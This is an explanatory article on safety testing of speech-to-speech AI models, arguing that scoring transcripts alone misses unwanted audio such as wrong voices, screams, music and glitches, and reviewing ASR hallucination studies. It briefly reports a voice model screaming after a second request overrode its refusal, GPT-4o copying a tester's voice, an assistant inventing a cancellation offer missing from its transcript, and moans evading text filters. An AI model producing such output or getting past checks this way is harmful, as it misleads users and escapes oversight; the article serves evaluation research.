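# Checking AI-generated speech for unwanted sounds and voices that a transcript does not show

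## How speaking models are tested for safety

A speech-to-speech model is an AI system that takes in spoken audio and generates audio in reply. In older voice assistants, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) software read it aloud. The reply existed as text before anyone heard it, and the TTS software only added a voice.

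A speech-to-speech model merges these steps. GPT-4o, an early example, uses one neural network for all its inputs and outputs and answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the model's tests and safeguards; a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. Newer models, such as those in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. A network that produces sound directly can also produce sound that nobody asked for, such as hiss, a burst of music, or a correct sentence in the wrong voice.

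### The usual test

Most safety tests of these models check whether they give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests. Testers usually start with a written prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, and use text-to-speech (TTS) software to turn it into audio. The model receives the audio and answers aloud, and its answer is transcribed. A text classifier or a language model then scores the transcript. This last step is transcript-based scoring, which means judging a spoken output only by its transcript.

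In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o by voicing its existing safety prompts with its TTS system, Voice Engine, and running its standard text classifier over transcripts of the answers. The share of answers classified as safe was 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio. The share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse was 0.89 in text and 0.91 in audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained into the model in text carried over well to speech. The test covered only the words, so an answer with harmless wording and a scream behind it would have counted as safe.

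Using text in the evaluation saves a great deal of work. OpenAI already had written datasets and software for grading written answers, and it could reuse both by converting only the prompts to audio. Language-model judges also still perform less well when they listen to audio, so Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, gave their judge transcripts of the spoken requests.

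Testing with spoken prompts is worthwhile because a model may refuse a typed request but comply with a spoken one. Savoldi and colleagues had volunteers record harmful statements and requests, then gave the recordings to eight models. The odds of a harmful or borderline answer with text-only versions of the same material were 0.38 times the odds with speech. OpenAI's result for GPT-4o therefore may not hold for other models.

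Transcript-based scoring is also common outside safety work. In *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of general answer quality, the researchers transcribed each spoken answer three times with automatic speech recognition, had a language model grade each transcript from 1 to 10, and averaged the grades. In *CoSTA* (2026), a paper on making spoken dialogue models more efficient to run, the judge is likewise instructed to rate the "output transcription". A few evaluations score answers in more than one form. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), judges graded the same answers once as raw audio and once as transcripts, with tags for tone and background sound where such tags existed.

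Little has been published on how speaking models are tested for safety. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech. Only 11 came with a safety evaluation that named the languages it covered, and ten of those evaluations covered only written output. The exception was for Raon Speech, a model for English and Korean. Some of the 38 models accept speech but answer only in writing, so the count overstates the gap for models that speak.

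Speech carries more than words, and researchers have separate tests for the rest. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (de Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025) sorts speech evaluations by what they measure, including linguistic content, understanding, speaker identity, delivery, and signal quality. A plain transcript is enough to evaluate linguistic content and understanding.

### Where the transcript comes from

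Evaluators can get a transcript by running automatic speech recognition (ASR) on the finished audio or by using the text that some models write alongside their speech. The model's own text may not match the audio.

ASR at least works from the sound that reaches the user, but it makes its own mistakes, and some of them look like correct transcription. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure in which the software writes fluent text unrelated to the speech it received, an error that a grader with only the transcript cannot detect.

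*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) found that speech models tend to produce poorer language when they generate sound alone, and that an internal text stream helps them plan the wording. This text is therefore closer to a plan for the speech than to a record of it.

Researchers measure the mismatch by transcribing the audio with ASR and computing the word error rate against the model's text:

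WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words in the reference text

In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of full-duplex models, this rate was over 23% when the researchers aligned text and audio only utterance by utterance. Aligning them word by word, with a short delay on the audio, reduced it to about 7.2%. The reference dialogues scored 4.5% on the same measure, so much of the 7.2% is probably ASR error.

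Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for 12 models in *TELEVAL*, a benchmark of Chinese conversation. Text and speech agreed by more than 90% for ten of the models, with Qwen2.5-Omni highest at about 99%. MiMo-Audio-Instruct was lowest, at about 32%, yet it had the best score on safety and morality, 99.36%, which the researchers had computed from its text. Its audio was also the poorest in quality, so ASR errors may account for some of the gap between its text and speech, as Li and colleagues caution for such scores in general. Even so, an evaluator can learn very little from that safety score about what a user of the model would have heard.

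In long conversations, a speech model's own text mostly errs by missing repetition in the audio. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played recorded human speech to two models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, for up to an hour at a time, with and without a fix for this collapse. One symptom of the collapse is that a model keeps repeating the same phrase. Across 160 runs, the models' own text showed this repetition in 63, while transcripts of the audio, made with a small version of the speech recognition program Whisper, showed it in 87. Nearly every run with repetition in the text also had it in the audio, but about 30% of the runs with repetition in the audio looked clean in the text. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the count depends on which version of Whisper is used. In one set of 40 Moshi runs, the small version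 found 2 repetitive runs and a larger version found 8.

A transcript can also include words that the model never spoke. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), MiniCPM-o 4.5 sometimes wrote text well ahead of its speech, so it may never have spoken the last words. The researchers had to trim the text before they could compare it with the audio. A safety test that relied on an untrimmed transcript could fault a model for something it never said aloud.

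*Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a case from June 2026 in which a transcript omitted part of what a voice assistant said. The assistant, built on OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, helped customers choose device-protection plans. After listing six plans, it offered, unprompted, to cancel the customer's subscription and gave an invented expiry date. The logged transcript broke off after the word "I", just before the error, and the system gave no warning. The user who posted the report saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing. One person's account can't establish how common the fault is, but an evaluator working from logs would miss it.

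OpenAI's *Realtime* API reference says that a separate ASR model transcribes the user's side of the conversation, and advises treating those transcripts as a "rough guide". It also says that when a user interrupts and the application cuts the unplayed audio, the server deletes its transcript of that reply, including the part the user heard. It is therefore safer for a safety test to save the audio and transcribe that. The model's own text is still useful as a cross-check, because a large disagreement between the two transcripts marks a clip that someone should listen to.

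### The limitations OpenAI listed in 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI reported that it scored only the text of GPT-4o's answers, except where the audio itself needed judging, as in tests of whether the model imitated voices. It listed three limitations of this method.

The first concern was the reliability of the text-to-speech (TTS) software. Equations, code and text that depends on spacing or symbols do not convert well to speech. OpenAI gave a notation-heavy mathematics question about transformations on a set of polynomials as a bad example, and a question in ordinary words about how much light a telescope gathers as a good one. It left out unsuitable material or rewrote it beforehand. When the model still made an error, the cause could be either the model or the TTS software.

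OpenAI's second concern was that synthetic prompts might not resemble what people say to a voice assistant. It had tested voice samples from 27 English speakers from many countries and found no difference in safety behavior between voices, but it had not tested intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. Later work suggests that synthetic speech alone can shift results. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI models as safety judges of spoken dialogue, researchers replaced original recordings of harmless conversations with TTS versions, and the judges' safety scores rose slightly but consistently. A shift this small matters little for flagrant cases but more when comparing models with close scores. For GPT-Live, OpenAI added recordings from consenting users to its synthetic prompts.

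The last limitation was that GPT-4o's spoken answers could have properties that text does not capture. OpenAI named background noises, sound effects and replies in an "out-of-distribution voice", meaning a voice other than the one set for the conversation. Such properties are called audio artifacts here. Better TTS and more realistic prompts do not help detect them, because the information is lost when the model's speech is transcribed. OpenAI proposed running auxiliary classifiers, separate models that label the audio itself, and using their results together with the transcript scores. Its example was a classifier that checks the voice.

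### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here usually "problem" and "no problem". Most classifiers compute a score for each clip and flag the clip if its score is at or above a threshold. Researchers choose the threshold, and their choice affects how many clips are flagged. Kim and colleagues scored repetition by the share of four-word sequences that recur within a 32-word stretch, and they counted a run as repetitive if two stretches in a row scored at least 0.30. This rule flagged 14 of 20 long Moshi runs. On the same recordings, it flagged 17 with the threshold at 0.20 and 11 with the threshold at 0.40.

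Researchers check how often a classifier is right by comparing its flags with human judgments. Kim and colleagues did this for gibberish, another symptom of the collapse. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text of 40 one-minute clips and labeled each as gibberish or not. Eight people listened to the same clips, and by the human standard a clip counted as gibberish only if at least five of them said it was.

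| | Listeners heard gibberish | Listeners did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini flagged the clip | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini did not flag it | 4 | 16 |

Three measures come out of these four counts:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 20 / (20 + 0) = 1.00.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags: 20 / (20 + 4) = 0.83.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it flags: 0 / (0 + 16) = 0.

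A lower threshold catches more real cases, which raises recall, but it usually also flags more harmless clips, which lowers precision. Both figures also depend on how the researchers chose the clips. Kim and colleagues picked 20 clips that Gemini had flagged and 20 that it had not, and 4 of the unflagged 20 were gibberish. If that proportion held in a collection where Gemini flagged only one clip in ten, 1,000 clips would yield 100 correct flags and 180 misses, and recall would fall from 0.83 to about 0.36.

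Text graders make mistakes too, so transcript scores are not an error-free standard for judging audio classifiers. Savoldi and colleagues compared their language-model judge with human labels on 250 answers. For the label "unsafe", its precision was 0.85 and its recall was 0.57. Most of its errors involved a middle category, "controversial", so the recall makes the judge look worse than it is. It confused a plainly safe answer with a plainly unsafe one in only 4 of the 250 cases.

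### Measuring a model and blocking its output

One way developers use classifiers is to measure, before release, how often a model produces some kind of bad output. The classifier can run slowly, work on complete recordings and pass doubtful clips to human listeners. A false flag wastes only a few minutes of a listener's time.

A classifier can block the output during a live conversation, but it has to classify the audio before all of it has arrived, and its mistakes affect the user. OpenAI ran GPT-4o's voice classifier during live conversations and cut off the reply if the voice did not match the intended one. It acknowledged that this ended conversations in languages other than English more often than necessary. OpenAI says the live checks on its GPT-Live models can also respond in milder ways, by steering or interrupting a reply, playing a spoken safety message or showing support resources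 in text, and that they end the conversation only in higher-risk cases.

A published figure may describe the model alone or the model with its safeguards switched on. For GPT-Live, OpenAI had its red teamers (testers who try to provoke bad behavior) work without the live checks, so that they tested only what the model itself had learned. The two figures can differ a good deal. If a model produces an artifact in a share p of its replies, and a live classifier blocks a share r of those cases (its recall), users still hear the artifact in p × (1 − r) of replies. If p is 1 in 1,000 and r is 0.9, that is 1 in 10,000. A developer who also uses the blocking classifier to measure p will undercount, because the cases it fails to block are also missing from the measurement, so p has to come from another source.

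## Which sounds count as undesirable

A transcript leaves out most of what a listener hears, and nearly all of what it leaves out is harmless. Every spoken reply has a pitch and a pace, and many have small pauses or breaths. Developers also deliberately add some harmless properties that are inaudible or barely noticeable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the launch announcement for its current voice models, says that supported audio now includes SynthID, a watermark that lets OpenAI's verification tool recognize the clip.

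A sound is undesirable if the transcript does not show it and a stated policy or quality standard forbids it. The standard can be a developer's rule for its own model, a platform's published policy, or a customer's instructions for one application. It should be written down before the test starts, because people disagree about which sounds are strange or unpleasant. Two evaluators who flag whatever bothers them could report very different rates of undesirable sounds for the same model.

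### Kinds of artifact

GPT-4o produced an off-distribution voice, which OpenAI called an "out-of-distribution voice", when it copied a tester's voice. OpenAI allows GPT-4o to use only preset voices made with voice actors. Switching from one preset voice to another breaks that rule but probably harms nobody. Imitating a real person is more serious. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms drawn from incidents with speech generators, covers people whose voices are copied without permission, people whose synthetic voices say things they never said, and listeners deceived by a synthetic voice. It also covers people who never use a speech generator but suffer economic or reputational harm because of one.

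Harmful sound events include gunfire, screams and sexual sounds, which can frighten or distress the listener. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because such speech may be more evocative or harmful aloud than in text. It enforced this by running a text classifier over a transcript of the user's request. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not designed these measures for moans, screams, gunshots or other sound effects, though it had some evidence that the model refused requests for sound effects more generally.

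Music and singing can harm musicians and other copyright holders if a model reproduces their work. OpenAI built filters to block GPT-4o outputs containing music. For the first limited release of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's voice feature, it also instructed the model not to sing at all. This instruction covered even original tunes, which would not copy anyone's work.

Background noise and digital glitches, such as hiss, clicks or speech that speeds up, mostly break quality standards. They can make the answer unpleasant to hear or cause the listener to miss part of it.

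Delivery is the way a model speaks its words, including tone, accent and emphasis. GPT-4o's red teamers worried that false claims might be more persuasive if the model spoke them emotively or emphatically. OpenAI's usage policies forbid deliberately misleading people, whatever the tone, so emphasis would make an existing violation worse. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI did not compare emphatic speech with the same words in a flat voice. In a study with more than 3,800 participants in the United States, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips of human speech, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person.

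More often, bad delivery violates a customer's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, developers can set an agent's tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. If a developer asks for a calm agent and gets a sarcastic one, the agent has failed a quality standard even if every word is correct.

A compositional risk is harm that depends on voice and words together, such as a child's voice speaking sexual content. Either might be acceptable separately, with the words spoken by an adult voice on a service for adults or the child's voice used in a reading lesson. The combination puts children at risk, including any real child whose voice the audio resembles. A false claim generated in a politician's voice can harm both the politician and the listeners.

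### Poor quality and policy violations

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list two separate known limitations of the June 2025 update to Advanced Voice Mode. The first is "minor decreases in audio quality", including unexpected variations in tone and pitch, which were more noticeable with some voices. The second is "rare hallucinations" that produced unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish or background music. These hallucinations predated the update, and OpenAI wrote that they persisted and that it was still investigating them.

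The distinction matters when evaluators add up their results, because a single total can hide a problem that separate counts would show. Suppose a model produces hiss in 30 of 1,000 replies and a celebrity's voice in one, for a total of 31 artifacts. If the developer removed the hiss, the total would fall by 97%, but the model would impersonate the celebrity as often as before.

Some of the sounds in OpenAI's second group could violate a policy as well as a quality standard. For example, background music might reproduce a copyrighted recording. Gibberish is usually just a failed answer. An imitation advertisement is hard to classify because it may combine intelligible words with a jingle. The jingle is an audio artifact, but the words would appear in a transcript, where a text grader could catch the sales pitch.

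A quality fault can also become a violation as it gets worse. A slight drift in pitch leaves the approved voice recognizable, but a large one may make it sound like another person. Evaluators have to decide how severe a fault must be to count as a violation, and they should report that threshold with the result.

### The AudioSafetyBench taxonomy

For policy violations, an evaluator can start from rules that audio platforms already publish. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, collected the safety policies of more than 20 platforms for podcasts, meetings, voice chat and live streaming, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch. With help from a language model, they extracted the enforceable rules and merged them into one taxonomy, on which they built a test collection called AudioSafetyBench. Their detection software uses these labels:

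| What the label describes | Labels |
|---|---|
| Voice | Child; more than 6,000 named celebrities and public figures |
| Sound event | Gunfire or explosions; distress; sexual sounds; breaking or forced entry; violence or struggle; crashes |
| Spoken content | Violence, terrorism and weapons; crime, fraud, drugs and other illegal activity; hate and harassment; sexual content; self-harm; misinformation and unauthorized advice; breaches of privacy; anything else that is risky |

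The taxonomy treats compositional risks as combinations of a voice and spoken content, such as a child's voice with sexual content or a public figure's voice with misinformation or terrorism.

The rules also depend on the service. A voice-cloning company may need to reject a recording because it contains a restricted person's voice. In ordinary voice chat, Kang and colleagues expect most of the risk to come from the words. A cloning company could therefore reject a recording of a well-known politician that a voice chat service would allow.

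The taxonomy's origin limits its use for testing speech-to-speech models. Many of the platforms carry recordings and conversations made by people, whose voices do not suddenly change into someone else's mid-sentence. The taxonomy has no labels for music, hiss, digital glitches or an unsuitable accent, and its voice labels cover only children and public figures. If a model copied the voice of an adult user who was not famous, no voice label would apply.

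OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o covers that case because it permits a short list of voices and forbids all others. However, the rule does not identify whose voice the model used, which an evaluator needs to know to judge how serious the violation is. Evaluators can do better by combining the two approaches, using a list of approved voices to find deviations and a list of high-risk voices to rank them.

### When the same sound can be acceptable or forbidden

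A detector's label describes a sound. To decide whether the sound is a violation, an evaluator also needs to know what the user asked for, what else was happening in the conversation and which rule applies.

Kang and colleagues included "hard benign" examples in AudioSafetyBench. These are harmless clips with sounds or words that could trigger a false alarm, such as sirens in films, and they imitate news reports, historical discussions, safety training and entertainment. A siren behind a news report about a fire is part of the report, but the same siren in a reply to a driver could make them look for an ambulance. A siren detector would correctly detect the siren in both clips, although only the second is a problem.

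A rule against all non-speech sound would also flag sound effects that suit the story being told. In 2024, Digital Trends reported that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode could not create whole songs but did generate background effects for bedtime stories. Examples in VentureBeat's *Uncanny ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode is blowing minds* included thunder and footsteps.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the user asked for a sound effect. In a test described in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice is out*, an early user asked for a science-fiction thriller with atmosphere, particularly through onomatopoeia (words that imitate sounds). The model also added a couple of actual sound effects, which went somewhat beyond the request but seemed harmless.

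The product's limits were not always predictable. VentureBeat reported that it could reproduce the sound of an intercom voice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new voice mode can bark like a dog* describes a user who asked it to play an airline pilot with intercom distortion and turbine noise. After several tries it began well, then stopped and cited policy violations. The ban on music is similarly unclear for beatboxing. Digital Trends described a user who got the model to perform a short birthday rap and then beatbox. An evaluator would have to decide whether vocal percussion is music before counting violations.

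Laughter may be undesirable only because of its timing, even if the same laugh would be fine after a joke. In *Introducing GPT‑Live*, Willison (2026) reports that a preview of the model he was testing interrupted him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes. He thought one trigger was a question about where owls hide before dusk. He called the laughter "rude and condescending" and reported it to OpenAI, after which it seemed to become less likely. A laughter detector can find such clips, but someone still has to judge whether the laughter fits the conversation.

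Breaths and coughs rarely break any rule. The Decoder described a demonstration in which ChatGPT counted quickly, took an audible breath after "30" and then sounded slightly winded, none of which showed in the transcript. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT could also clear its throat. A company could reasonably forbid such sounds in a customer-service agent, but without such a rule they are features of a humanlike voice. If a recording mixes both sides of the conversation, a cough may be the user's, so it helps to record the model's output separately.

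Whispering changes how words sound without changing the words. It would suit a bedtime story, which OpenAI mentions as a use of ChatGPT's voice features, but it would be a quality fault on a telephone helpline whose operator had asked for clear, professional speech. None of the rules described so far forbids whispering itself.

A fictional character's voice is harder to classify because two reasonable rules, staying within the approved voices and not imitating real people, can give different answers. OpenAI says that GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person. A gruff voice for a dragon may sound quite unlike the preset voice, but it imitates nobody. An accurate performance of a character played by a famous actor may also closely imitate the actor. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether the voice left the approved set and whether it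 resembled a real person.

### Accents

Accent is part of delivery, but unlike a hiss or a misplaced laugh, it raises questions of fairness. In some tests of GPT-4o, red teamers heard the model speak languages other than English with a non-native accent. OpenAI listed this among the model's known limitations and said it might raise concerns about bias toward certain accents and languages. In July 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-Live may also have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages.

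Speakers of those languages get a worse product or hear their language spoken as if by a foreigner. *Not My Voice!* lists stereotyping, erasure and homogenisation as harms to people whom speech generators exclude. One odd-sounding reply would do little of this harm, but a model that speaks some languages well and others consistently badly might do much more. Evaluators therefore need to compare results across languages as well as judge single clips.

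A user may also want a foreign accent. eWeek's *OpenAI Releases Its Most Advanced AI Speech Model & Realtime API Updates* lists speaking "empathetically in a French accent" as an example of a request that gpt-realtime can follow. An accent classifier could give that reply the same label as an unrequested French accent in a Spanish lesson. A language spoken in many countries has no single correct native accent. Unless a developer has specified an accent, an evaluator can report a mismatch as a quality or fairness concern but should not count it as a policy violation.

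### What users have reported

Users of voice products have encountered several of these artifacts in everyday use. Around the time of the June 2025 update, one user reported that ChatGPT suddenly played an advertisement during a conversation, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural*. OpenAI did not serve ads at the time. The report comes from only one person, but it is credible because OpenAI itself has described unintended sounds that resemble ads.

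Another 2025 case involved Sol, one of ChatGPT's preset voices. *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation* (Disotto, TechRadar) describes a clip in which a user asked about download speeds and Sol began to answer normally, then sounded more and more "demonic". TechRadar could not reproduce the fault. Under OpenAI's rule, the result might count as an off-distribution voice, but it sounds more like a glitch than an imitation of anyone. A voice classifier might flag it either way, and a listener would have to decide whether to count it as an off-distribution voice or a glitch.

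Some faults may come from the app rather than the model. *Advanced Voice Mode Bug*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes playback on iOS, macOS and Windows that became steadily faster and higher in pitch after the user switched between Advanced and Standard voice modes. If the fault was in the playback software, the model's audio may have been normal, and an evaluator who saved that audio would have missed what the user heard. Another forum post, *Voice System Issues on Desktop*, reports robotic voices with a strange accent on desktop, while the same voices worked correctly in the mobile app.

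In the desktop complaint, a user wrote that voice mode inserted "phrases that I never said", such as thanks for watching a video. That wording suggests errors in the transcript of the user's speech, so the model may not have made any unwanted sound.

In the best-known example of a scream, the user asked for it. Al-Sibai's *It Turns Out ChatGPT’s Voice Mode Can Scream* describes a video in which a user asked ChatGPT to scream like a human being. It declined at first, screamed when the user asked again, and produced a longer scream on request. The video is evidence that the model could scream and that its refusal was easy to overcome, but not that it screams spontaneously. The Decoder's report on the 2024 release describes a smaller surprise that is closer to spontaneous. ChatGPT made a dog's bark, a pig's grunt and a chicken's cluck at a user's request, then laughed without being asked.

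None of these reports includes a rate. OpenAI called its hallucinated sounds "rare" but published no figure, and users are much more likely to share a demonic voice than a faint click. Most of the reports also concern Advanced Voice Mode, which GPT-Live has since replaced as the default. In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week used ChatGPT's voice features, including dictation. A fault that affected one in a million of them each week would affect about 150 people, which is easily enough to produce a few viral clips.

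## The argument against scoring the transcript alone

Many of the sounds that users have reported, such as a laugh at the wrong moment, leave the words of a reply unchanged. An accurate transcript of such a reply is identical to the transcript of a normal one. The argument against scoring transcripts alone has three premises:

1. Transcription turns many different recordings into the same text.
2. Some policies allow one of those recordings and forbid another.
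3. A grader that receives only the text gives all of them the same verdict.

It follows that the grader is wrong about some recordings, and that replacing it with a better one would not help. In symbols, let x be a recording, T(x) its transcript and g(T(x)) the grader's verdict. For any two recordings,

T(x₁) = T(x₂) implies g(T(x₁)) = g(T(x₂))

If the policy allows x₁ and forbids x₂, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This holds however g works, whether g is a list of banned words, a language model or a careful person reading the transcript.

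### Evidence for the premises

Researchers broadly agree that transcription loses information. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "inherently lossy" for systems that transcribe speech before a language model processes it. The language model gets the words but no paralinguistic features, meaning accent, emotion and other aspects of how a person speaks. The paper is about models that receive speech, but a grader that works from transcripts loses the same features.

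Some policies depend on information that a transcript loses. OpenAI's rule that GPT-4o may use only preset voices is about which voice is speaking, and a plain transcript does not record that. Sexual content can also be wordless. Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, point out that moaning can convey explicit content and get past text-based detection.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built on the same reasoning, but it covers what people say to models rather than what models say. Part of the test keeps the words of a request fixed and changes the speaker, the delivery or the background. In one task, the model gets the same request, such as how to replace a ceiling light bulb, in an adult's voice and in a child's. It should help the adult but send the child to a grown-up. Wang and colleagues checked that every transcript in this part was harmless by itself,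 so a model could not work out the right response from the words alone.

### One sentence, four recordings

Suppose a delivery company's voice assistant says "Your order will arrive on Friday" in four recordings. The company requires the approved voice and forbids gunfire and sexual sounds.

| Clip | What the customer hears | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The approved voice, with a quiet background | Yes |
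| B | The approved voice, with a gunshot after "arrive" | No |
| C | A copy of the customer's own voice | No |
| D | The approved voice, followed by a moan | No |

An accurate transcriber writes the same six words for all four recordings, so a grader that reads only the transcript will either wrongly pass B, C and D or wrongly flag A.

In practice, almost all recordings of this sentence would be like A. If 997 of 1,000 were acceptable, the grader would do best to pass them all, and it would be right 99.7% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would think the grader was excellent, even though its recall for the forbidden clips would be zero.

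A language-model grader may give different answers when it scores the same transcript twice, but this variation is unrelated to the sound. If it flags a transcript with probability q, it will on average flag a share q of the forbidden clips with that transcript and the same share of the allowed ones.

The argument is weaker for recordings with different words, because the words can be evidence of the sounds. A recording of a bank robbery story is more likely to contain a gunshot than a recording of a weather forecast, so a grader that reads only transcripts could do better than chance on a mixed collection. It still could not distinguish between two recordings of the same robbery story when only one contains a gunshot.

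### OpenAI's filter for erotic and violent speech

GPT-4o's filter for erotic and violent speech is a documented example of the problem. OpenAI ran it on a transcript of the user's request, so it did not check the reply. If two users asked for a story about a storm and one reply included a scream, the filter would pass both requests.

OpenAI also ran the classifier over transcripts of GPT-4o's replies and blocked certain high-severity categories. This second check could catch harmful words that the user had not asked for. It would miss a wordless scream unless the transcript happened to include some text for it.

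OpenAI acknowledges that it had not designed these measures for sound effects, but only in footnote M of the web version of the system card. The PDF has the same section without the footnote, so someone who read only the PDF could easily assume that the filter covered sounds as well as words.

The footnote also mentions refusals, which would help when a user asks for a scream. But OpenAI gave no refusal rate, and in the video Al-Sibai described, the user got a scream by asking a second time. Refusals also do not prevent sounds that nobody requested.

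### When the transcript is wrong

Even a perfect transcript has the problem described so far. ASR software also invents and omits words, and either mistake can change a safety score.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) measured how often Whisper large-v3 invents words. They collected 301,317 audio files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, and removed anything labeled as speech, singing or music, so the correct transcript of every file was empty. Whisper produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of the files. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. A few outputs were obscene threats, which a text grader would probably flag as harmful.

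Other researchers have found much higher rates for the same model. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, tested 15 speech recognizers on 630 clips without speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested five versions of Whisper on silence, music and other sounds. *AURA* (2026), a paper on reducing these errors, includes results for a collection of city sounds. The rates for Whisper large-v3 were:

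| Study | Audio without speech | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files, no music | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Borodin and colleagues | 630 clips, some with music | Any letters, after removal of sound tags | 77.0% |
| *AURA* | City sounds | Text left after normalization | 89.2% |
| *AURA* | City sounds | Raw text | 98.0% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds | Any words | 89.9% |
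| Zolkepli | The same 1,168 clips | Any output, even a single full stop | 100% |

The paired rows show that the counting rule explains some of the spread. The rate also depends on the type of sound and the length of the clip. In Borodin and colleagues' test, large-v3 wrote words for 25% of the silent clips and 97% of the music clips. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to set durations, the rate was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. An evaluator therefore can't adopt a published rate and has to test the transcriber on sounds like those the speech model might make.

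Another of Barański and colleagues' experiments is closer to a safety test, because most spoken replies contain speech. They took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They detected invented or endlessly repeated text in under 0.5% of the files with one-second sounds and about 45% of those with thirty-second sounds. These counts are probably too low, because the method recognized only repetition and phrases from a list of common inventions. Still, they suggest that a single gunshot will usually add nothing to the transcript, while a long stretch of noise may add many words that nobody said.

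Text invented during transcription can also distort a safety score when real violations are rare. Zolkepli summarizes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with a language disorder, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, such as descriptions of violence, which is nearly 4 harmful inventions per 1,000 clips. If a speech model said something harmful in 1 of 1,000 replies, errors at that rate would outnumber the true cases. The rate for a speech model's output is probably lower, because the errors were more common for speakers with long pauses.

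#### Other recognizers

Recognizers other than Whisper also have this fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognizing whispered speech, reports that the newer recognizers Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files.

How often a recognizer writes words for audio without speech depends heavily on its design. Whisper's decoder works much like a language model, predicting each word from the audio and the words before it. When the audio contains little or no speech, it tends to write familiar phrases. Borodin and colleagues found that recognizers that align their output more closely with the audio usually wrote short fragments instead of fluent sentences. The best of these, Conformer-RNN-T, wrote words for only 1.9% of the clips without speech. It also had a slightly lower word error rate than Whisper large-v3 on clean audiobook recordings, at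 1.65% against 2.02%. For evaluators who work with clear English speech, changing the recognizer may be the easiest improvement.

#### The cost of suppressing invented words

Another remedy is voice activity detection, in which software finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and passes only those to the transcriber. In Barański and colleagues' test of speech mixed with other sounds, one such detector, SileroVAD, cut the share of files with detected invented text from about 21% to 0.2%. However, the detector would also remove a gunshot between two sentences. The transcript would be a more reliable record of the words, but it would lack the invented "thank you" that might have prompted someone to listen to the clip.

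Training a recognizer to return no text for non-speech sounds can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay-tuned version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for an untuned Whisper model. Borodin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they retrained part of a small Whisper model. The share of non-speech clips with invented output fell from 91.7% to 3.3%, but the number of spoken words the model dropped per minute rose from 1.6 to 33. The retrained model returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips and 38.7% of accented ones.

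A safety test could miss harmful words if its speech recognizer left them out of the transcript. If the recognizer dropped accented speech more often, a speech model would also seem safer in some accents than in others. Zolkepli's remedy was to train on both non-speech audio and recordings of people saying the phrases that recognizers commonly invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

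### How much of the harm is in the words

A developer could accept the argument and still reply that most harm comes from words, so a transcript misses little. GPT-4o's safety scores, which were nearly the same in text and audio, seem to support this. The PDF version of the system card gives lower figures than the web version:

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Answers classified as safe, web version | 0.99 | 1.0 |
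| Answers classified as safe, PDF version | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Harmless requests not refused, web version | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests not refused, PDF version | 0.81 | 0.82 |

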